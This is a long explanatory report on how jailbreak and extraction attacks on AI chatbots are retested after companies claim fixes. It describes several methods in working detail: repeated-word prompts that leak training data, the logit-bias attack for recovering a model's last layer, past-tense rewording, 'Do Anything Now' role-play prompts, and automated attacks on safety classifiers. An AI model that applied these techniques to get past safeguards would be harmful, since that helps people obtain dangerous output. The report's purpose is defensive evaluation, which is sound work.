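Closing OpenAI's platform doesn't end fine-tuning of its models everywhere. In February 2026 Microsoft extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers of Foundry, its AI platform, according to a company blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Hundreds of customers were using fine-tuned versions of these models.

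Other companies sell fine-tuning of open models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises fine-tuning of the Chinese model families Qwen, GLM and Kimi, in which customers write their own training procedure and own the result. Such a provider could screen files and test finished models as OpenAI did, but a customer it turned away could download the same weights and train them elsewhere, where no company could inspect the data.

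## How can anyone tell a blocked prompt from a repaired weakness?

Egler and colleagues rebuilt each old attack and ran it on OpenAI's live service, so they could show that the company's fine-tuning checks still let old attacks through. Claims that a company has fixed a jailbreak usually rest on much less evidence, often one failed attempt with the published prompt, like BGR's single request in Scots Gaelic. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the company blocked that prompt, made the model resist the whole method, or changed nothing.

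### A retest in four steps

A tester can tell these apart by moving gradually away from what the researchers published:

1. Send the published prompts word for word, many times each.
2. Send close variants, such as the same prompts with a few words changed.
3. Use the published method to make new attacks on new requests.
4. Have someone who knows how the fix works design an attack to get around it.

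A block on one example prompt fails by the third step at the latest, while a fix for the underlying technique survives that step. The final step shows how long the fix is likely to last. The tester also sends harmless requests in the same format to check that the chatbot isn't just refusing more.

In the earlier example of the ten crossword prompts, suppose the company announces a fix, and a tester makes 200 attempts of each kind before it and 200 after it. All the numbers are invented:

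| What the tester sends | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The ten published crosswords | 60% succeed | 0% succeed |
| The same crosswords with reworded clues | 58% succeed | 15% succeed |
| New crosswords hiding new requests | 55% succeed | 52% succeed |
| Harmless crosswords | 2% refused | 4% refused |

The published crosswords alone suggest a complete repair, but the success rate for new ones fell by only three percentage points. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the rates before and after, and *n* attempts each time, the standard error of the difference is

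$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{200}+\frac{0.52\times0.48}{200}}\approx 0.05$$

Two tests of an unchanged chatbot would often differ by about five points, so a three-point drop is no evidence of a repair. The company has blocked the ten crossword prompts it knew about and most near copies, but an ordinary new crossword still works, so the tester can skip the last step.

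### Repeated words and ChatGPT's training data

The best-documented retest of variants concerns a privacy leak. Language models can reproduce some of their pretraining text word for word, including people's contact details. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group mostly from Google DeepMind, looked for such passages in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They couldn't see OpenAI's training data, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched.

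ChatGPT seemed safe when the researchers gave it random snippets to continue. Only 0.02% of its tokens belonged to memorised passages, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a sibling model that isn't trained for conversation. But when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly, it sometimes broke off after several hundred repetitions and wrote other text, some of it copied from its training data. This raised the rate of memorised text about 150-fold. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

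Nasr and colleagues aren't certain why this happens. In pretraining, a special marker separates one document from the next, and the model learns to ignore everything before it. They suspect that a long run of one token has a similar effect, so the model ignores the conversation and starts a new document. Measurements inside Llama 7B, an open model, support this, although that model didn't leak training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could repeat words of two or three tokens thousands of times, but after about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the chance that it would repeat the word again fell from 90% to below 0.1%.

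The researchers told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. Their companion post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, said a company could easily respond by filtering out requests to repeat a word. That would stop one exploit without fixing the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised text and can be pushed into revealing it.

OpenAI did add such a filter. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever'* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag these requests as violations of its terms. Around the time of publication, OpenAI's API also started to reject prompts that repeated one token many times, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024). Breitenbach and Wood worked on security at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products.

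In January 2024 the Dropbox team tried repeating two-token phrases instead of single tokens, and OpenAI's filter let them through. GPT-3.5 responded to one repeated phrase with text from a software manual, and GPT-4 responded to another with a passage from the Book of Genesis. Nasr and colleagues had found that words of several tokens never worked, but they had asked the model to do the repeating, while Dropbox put the repetitions in the prompt. Breitenbach and Wood concluded that the filter missed the longer phrases because it had followed the Nasr paper's emphasis on single tokens.

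Dropbox's evidence of a leak is weaker than the original. It consists of a few examples from public texts, without success rates, and GPT-4 didn't produce the Bible passage every time. The longest match with the manual was 43 tokens, short of Nasr's threshold. But OpenAI confirmed that both models had a training-data extraction vulnerability. Dropbox reported its results on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI was blocking repeated phrases of several tokens too. Dropbox had also reported that very long replies could be used to run up costs. OpenAI added a time limit for them but never confirmed that this was a bug.

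The wider filter stops much more of the technique, but it works on prompts and removes nothing from the model. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that an ordinary test can miss most of the passages a chatbot is known to have memorised. They gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%.

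### Closing a leak by changing the API

A second leak got a different response. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used two API options to recover the last layer of some of OpenAI's models.

A model's last layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In symbols, the scores for a prompt *p* are

$$z(p)=W\,g(p)$$

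where *g*(*p*) is the internal list and *W* is the last layer's table of weights. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while *h* is typically a few thousand. However many prompts a customer sends, all the score lists are combinations of the same *h* columns of *W*. The customer can collect score lists until new ones add no new information, and the number of independent lists is then *h*. On an open model with *h* = 2,048, the count came to 2,047. The same calculation also gives *W* itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

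OpenAI's API didn't return these scores. It did show the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and customers could add a bias to any token's score, for example to stop a model from using a word. A large bias *B* pushes an unlikely token *i* into the visible five, next to a reference token *R*. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log probabilities that the API returns, then

$$z_i-z_R=y_i-y_R-B$$

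Repeating this for the whole vocabulary recovers every score relative to *R*. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's internal list, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the whole layer of one GPT-3.5 version would cost under $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model, and they saw no obvious way to extract the others.

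Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. This is unusually good evidence that a finding caused a change, because the group included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper doesn't describe each company's change in detail, but the first defences it lists are removing the bias option or replacing it with a list of tokens the model may not use. A company could also stop customers from using the bias and log probabilities in the same request.

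Removing an API option can fix a weakness more completely than retraining the model, because the attack needs exact numbers that only the service can supply. If the API stops returning them, an attacker can't recover them by rewording the prompt. An API also has a limited number of options, so engineers can check each one, and anyone can confirm with a single request that an option has been removed. Refusal training only makes a harmful answer less likely, so an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works, as Hughes and colleagues did with thousands of random changes.

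Partial restrictions are weaker. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the fix, and worked out attacks on APIs more restricted than any company then offered. With both the bias and log probabilities, they needed a quarter of a request per score, or 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With the bias alone, their best attack took 3.7 requests per score, or 370,000 in total, which is slower and more expensive but still possible. They also warned that other settings might leak the same information. Removing the bias completely would take away a setting that developers use to control what a model writes.

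Most jailbreaks consist of ordinary messages, so few depend on a feature that a company can remove. The main exception is fine-tuning attacks, which require a service that OpenAI is now closing.

### How long shared prompts kept working

Many jailbreaks spread through online communities rather than papers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from a popular role-play prompt that told ChatGPT it had no restrictions. They put questions on 13 forbidden subjects to three dated versions of GPT-3.5, with and without the jailbreak prompts. These are the success rates, in percent:

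| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average shared prompt | Best shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 |

The shared prompts, which came from the 11 main communities, worked about as well in June as in March, then mostly stopped working in November. The rate for questions alone is high because the test included questions on subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice, which ChatGPT often answered.

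The November model still answered about 41% of forbidden questions asked directly, so it was no better at refusing them. But adding a jailbreak prompt now made an answer much less likely. The model refused even when Shen and colleagues combined the blocked prompts with harmless questions, such as a simple sum. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts.

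They then reworded the prompts slightly, by machine paraphrase or by adding typing errors, which raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The average prompt recovered less, from 10.3% to 38.8% at most, still slightly below the rate for the question alone. But an attacker can use only the best prompt, and fewer than ten rewordings were usually enough to beat the original rate.

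The safeguard blocked more than a list of famous prompts. The average success rate of 129 prompts from smaller communities also fell, from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November, although three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. The safeguard probably recognised a style of prompt, which puts it between a block on specific examples and a fix for the whole technique. Shen and colleagues had reported their findings to OpenAI but received no acknowledgement. The prompts were public, so OpenAI could easily have collected them itself.

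The website JailbreakChat let users vote on whether a prompt worked and change their votes later. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the net votes as a signal of a prompt's cumulative success. Net votes are a poor substitute for a retest, because a blocked prompt can keep its old votes unless people return to change them.

### Asking in the past tense

A blocked prompt can work again after a few words are changed, and putting a request in the past tense can be enough to create a new jailbreak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. With 20 rewordings per request, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, according to a GPT-4 judge. A stricter judge put it at 65%. A single rewording worked 57% of the time. Claude 3.5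 Sonnet was more resistant, with a success rate of 53% according to the GPT-4 judge and 25% according to the stricter one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried suffixes of the kind Zou and colleagues had introduced. The suffixes Zou and colleagues published had stopped working, but their method for making new ones still worked. By the stricter judge, suffixes made on Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while past-tense questions worked on 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% for GPT-4o. A retest using only the suffixes would have made GPT-4o look far safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though past-tense questions worked more often on GPT-4o. The 1% may be due as much to the suffixes transferring poorly from Vicuna as to any defence.

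They then tested a repair. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the result on 50 other requests, so the attacks were new ones made by the same method. These are the percentages by the GPT-4 judge:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attacks that succeed | Borderline harmless requests refused |
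|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Training on a few hundred examples can therefore teach a model to resist a whole technique, but the models that stopped nearly every attack also refused at least a fifth of the borderline harmless requests. The researchers thought more data would improve this trade-off. Developers also have to know which rewording to train on. Putting requests in the future tense worked less well than putting them in the past tense, but it still succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-4o.

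Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason step by step about its usage policies before they answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the test on them and got success rates of 84% and 78%, or 50% for both with the stricter judge. The models often gave generic information, so many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than these rates suggest. OpenAI's input filter for these models blocked 78% of the plain requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The filter had the same weakness as refusal training, a few months after the paper appeared. OpenAI may have finished much of the training before then, so this doesn't show that it ignored the finding.

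### Training a guard on a few examples

Patching can work much better than it did in these cases if a company does more than block strings. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), written by a group that included Anthropic staff, argues that no defence has yet stopped every jailbreak, so companies should also get good at spotting new ones and quickly blocking similar ones. The group simulated this with six known attack methods, including encoded requests and long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic.

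The defender sees one successful example of each attack method. A language model then writes about 1,000 imitations that use the same trick for other harmful requests, a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation. The defender uses these and a set of harmless messages to train a safety classifier that reads the user's input. They tested the classifier in front of GPT-4o and two small open models. It cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks made by the same methods, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants it hadn't seen, such as a different code or fictional setting.

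Training the classifier on the imitations cut the success rate across both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules, which resemble the string filters that companies seem to have used in 2023. After one example, the rules cut the success rate of new attacks by the same methods at least 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did when the attack changed form. This suggests that a classifier trained on imitations is a better patch than a text-matching rule.

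Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep false positives at their original level, and they report only a minimal increase in refusals of ordinary messages. The increase would probably be somewhat larger on messages from other sources, because the harmless training messages came from the same collection as the test messages.

The method also depends on noticing the first successful attack, and the experiment assumes that the company can do this soon after the reply has gone out. This is reasonable if an attacker needs many conversations to do damage, but not if one answer is enough. In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak was enough to take Claude Fable 5 offline. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one output can cause serious harm.

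They also warn that attackers who learn how the system works may design attacks around it. Their experiment doesn't cover an attacker who knows the fix, because they wrote the unseen variants in advance rather than in response to the trained classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, can get past protections against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Li and colleagues got past the protection on a Llama 2 model with fine-tuning data designed to evade it.

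### Old attacks on newer models

Rerunning old methods often gives encouraging results. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, and counted a success only if the answer gave concrete, complete content that matched the request. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a single model family. Some small models also had low rates, but only because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions, so a more capable successor could lose that resistance.

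The effort of rebuilding old attacks has limited this kind of testing, but AI agents now do much of the rebuilding. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers, eight of which had no official code, into working programs in an average of 28 minutes each. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. If a rebuilt attack scores ten points lower on a new model, the rebuilding may explain the difference.

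Fang and colleagues first ran the rebuilt attacks on the models the original papers had used. Most worked about as well as the papers had reported, so the companies seem to have done little to block these methods on the older models. The sample may exaggerate this, since the agents made a second attempt whenever a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the reported result.

They then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several older systems, using the same requests and judge. Resistance varied sharply between models and between types of attack. Each attack kept the default settings from its original paper, which its inventors had chosen for earlier models. A real attacker would adjust the settings for the model being attacked, so a low success rate can understate how vulnerable a model is.

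## What happened when outsiders attacked the classifiers that companies had added?

People competing for prize money keep changing their methods until something works, unlike the rebuilt attacks in *Jailbreak Foundry*. In 2025 several hundred competitors attacked a newer kind of protection, safety classifiers that guard the chatbot on a few of the most serious subjects. In 2026 a government institute used a program to attack the same kind of protection.

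Anthropic built its classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. That person would therefore need a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests rather than a single answer. The report says that when Anthropic first committed to solving this problem, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". It also concedes that the classifiers protect less well against threats that need only a little guidance.

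An experiment in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows why the company didn't rely on refusal training alone. It reran a random sample of prompts that paid attackers had written. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary refusal training lowered that only to 14%. Adding a classifier on the input cut the rate to 2%, and adding another on the output cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because attackers had reworded many questions until little of the harmful meaning remained.

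### Written rules and synthetic examples

Anthropic begins with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and what isn't, such as recipes for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on the list. Other programs translate these examples, reword them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply harmless conversations, which help the classifiers avoid false positives. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples.

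The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier rescores the reply at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. Let $s_t$ be its estimate, at token *t*, of the chance that the complete reply will be harmful. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced this estimate with the highest one so far:

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}s_\tau$$

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum estimate matches how the classifier works in use, because the system can't restart an answer it has cut off. For example, if the estimates for three tokens were 0.2, 0.95 and 0.3, and the limit were 0.9 (all invented), the reply would stop at the second token regardless of the third estimate.

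Anthropic credits earlier jailbreak research with demonstrating the problem and supplying attacks to train and test on. Sharma and colleagues name the "Do Anything Now" prompts that Shen, Chen and colleagues had collected as an example of what they wanted to stop. Sharma's team gave descriptions of known techniques to the model that wrote training attacks, and built some of their tests from published methods. But they say they did the work to meet commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for releasing more capable models, and Anthropic doesn't say that any particular paper led it to build the classifiers. Some of the research it cites, such as work on very long jailbreak prompts, was its own.

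### The private bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got passing answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. For each question, Anthropic collected answers from an unguarded model and listed the details they usually contained. A reply passed if it scored at least half as much on that list as the unguarded answers did on average.

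None of the 113 reports succeeded on every question, although nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best reports had exploited the grading, either by getting very long answers that scored points through length or by rewording questions until they sounded harmless.

We can learn little about a product from this result, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Anthropic disallowed one report that seemed to succeed on every question, because a software error had let the attacker receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. A real attacker could also have used that error. A few months later, Anthropic wrote that it recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

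A second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more computing power than the unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That increase was not statistically significant, but refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. When Anthropic trained the improved method on the prototype's broader set of rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

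### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 people who got past at least the first of eight questions on chemical weapons held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total.

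All four participants got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic counted only one of their attacks as universal. It called another borderline, partly because the attacker had fed in pieces of the answer to pass the last question, and decided that the other two didn't meet the contest's definition. The count of one success therefore leaves out three other methods that a person could have used to get the answers.

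Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Their answers were also less complete than an unguarded model's. On seven of the eight questions, the average passing answer scored 59% to 75% as high as the average unguarded one, partly because people moved on as soon as they passed.

The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally investigate users who kept setting them off.

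The often-cited figure of more than 3,700 hours of attacks with one full success covers only the public week. The private bounty adds at least 3,000 hours, but against a different and much stricter classifier. Later tests found more universal jailbreaks.

### The 2026 revision

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported further paid attacks on a system of the 2025 type, this time guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The successful methods either broke a request into harmless-looking pieces or made the model disguise its answer. The 2025 design was vulnerable because its output classifier checked each reply without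 the question it answered.

These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce capability less.

They replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads each reply alongside its prompt. This made the system more expensive, so they added a cheaper check that screens everything and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version the cheap check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the chatbot has already computed. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. These are the results for each stage of the work:

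| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system clearly adds much less computing than the old one, about 1% by Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, but that figure compares the new system with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the old pair in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

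The gain in robustness is less certain, because it rests on a single weakness. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average. If they turn up at random, the chance of finding one or none would still be

$$P(X\le 1)=e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 0.12$$

so an unimproved system would have done this well about one time in eight. The final version did withstand an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without anyone getting all eight answers. But a footnote in the paper reports that expert attackers outside the bounty had found universal jailbreaks for the version one step earlier, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak may therefore say more about the people who entered than about what a specialist team could do.

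### The UK institute's automated attack

On 17 February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where Davies leads work on jailbreaks, published the results of a fully automated attack. The program sees only whether a classifier blocks each message. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports these scores on questions about biological misuse that the program hadn't used while developing the attack:

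| Target | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, before the attack | 0% | not given | | |
| Anthropic's classifiers, after it | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | about $330 |
| The same, with basic prompting to draw out fuller answers | 68% | 80.4% | | |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | about $210 |

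A score measures how many of the expected technical details an answer contains. The institute gives no starting score for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to beat its classifiers, and that the attack would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bounty. OpenAI confirmed that no earlier automated attack had beaten its input classifier without starting from a human-made attack.

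The prices cover only running the program. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The accounts were also exempt from bans. Ordinary accounts that set off a classifier so often would probably have been shut down long before the program finished. The OpenAI test targeted only the classifier that reads the user's message.

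The attack had to beat only the classifiers, because the institute got past the models' own refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found. The institute describes this jailbreak as much easier to develop than the attack. That difference supports Anthropic's decision to add classifiers, even though the attack succeeded.

The institute didn't say in its announcement which version of Anthropic's classifiers the program attacked. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new system, and the announcement doesn't show whether that was still true.

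### Monitoring many requests instead of one

The institute told both companies before publishing, and both built mitigations specific to this attack. The announcement doesn't describe the mitigations or report a retest, so outsiders can't tell whether they would stop the general method or only the institute's version. According to the announcement, the institute is still working with both companies to test their defences. In earlier work, Davies says, his team found and reported a number of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and on OpenAI's GPT-5, and worked with the companies to fix them.

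The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop the method. Even a more accurate classifier that judges one message at a time gives an attacker feedback on every attempt, so someone who can send 800,000 messages can keep looking for its mistakes. The institute instead recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. The search is hard to hide from such monitoring because it needs a huge number of attempts, many of which get blocked.

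Blocked messages could make an attacker's account easy to spot. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% of ordinary messages, a customer who sends 1,000 will on average have fewer than one blocked. An account with 50 blocked messages would stand out, even though the classifier judged each one separately. If, to use invented numbers, a company banned accounts after 50 blocks and half of the 660,000 queries were blocked, the attacker would lose 6,600 accounts. A chemist with legitimate questions might also collect many blocks, so a company would need to look at what an account was asking before banning it.

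This kind of monitoring is better at catching people while they search for a jailbreak than when they use a finished one. Once a jailbreak exists, other people can use it in a few messages without triggering many blocks. Companies need another way to detect that use, and a quick way to respond.

Under Anthropic's 2025 plan, slower and more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks in past conversations, and outside firms watch black markets and forums. To respond quickly, the company trains a classifier on imitations of a newly found attack, a method that Peng and colleagues had tested. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from its private bounty, split by date. Training on imitations of prompts from the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one or two hours to evaluate, though putting it into use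 could take days. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. With these measures, Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available no more than one day in every five to ten.

### Harder to break, but still broken

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system tested, but one of the two models that Davies had compared took about 40 times as long to break as the other, over seven hours instead of ten minutes. Both tests concerned biological misuse. According to the report, the testers broke the earlier model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model.

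That change matters most for attackers who can only copy published jailbreaks. Almost anyone can spend ten minutes using a public jailbreak, but the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to invent a new one. A well-funded team can still get through. The institute argues that even imperfect safeguards can allow time to prepare by delaying when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

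Two models are too few to show a trend, however, and biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. Davies says that among recent models from different companies, some take his team about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. A model's general ability explains little of such differences, accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public attack competition.

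In May 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

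In July 2026, FAR AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. An attacker blocked by one company's classifiers can therefore switch to another company's chatbot.

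## Why did one reported jailbreak take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026?

A month before FAR AI published those test results, a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline. Amazon researchers found it within days of the model's release on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for every customer until 1 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

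### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable 5's classifiers redirect many cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

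The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had helped to attack these safeguards before release, for thousands of hours in total. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no help with cyberattacks from any single message. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5, which records that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak. Even so, the institute's result seems to have gone further than Amazon's, although Amazon's set off the crisis.

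The Amazon researchers told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Reports conflict on whether the government had asked Amazon to look for weaknesses. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate them, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

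The main events, in US Eastern time, were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a person close to the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The export-control directive arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
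| 16 June | Talks in Washington have ended without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export. It therefore covered tourists, immigrants and many of Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the government's decision to use export rules led to a shutdown for everyone.

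### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first programme for paying people who report software flaws, read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to repair the code, and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

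Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, reports a slightly more serious result, in which the model identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two accounts may describe the same output, since people often test a repair by trying the attack it should stop.

Moussouris believed in mid-June that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The public descriptions of it therefore come from Anthropic and from Moussouris, whom Anthropic had approached. The officials who judged it dangerous gave no technical details.

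### Was it a dangerous jailbreak?

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws were minor, already known, and simple enough for other public models to find without a jailbreak. Two weeks later, it said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws. It also said that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of them.

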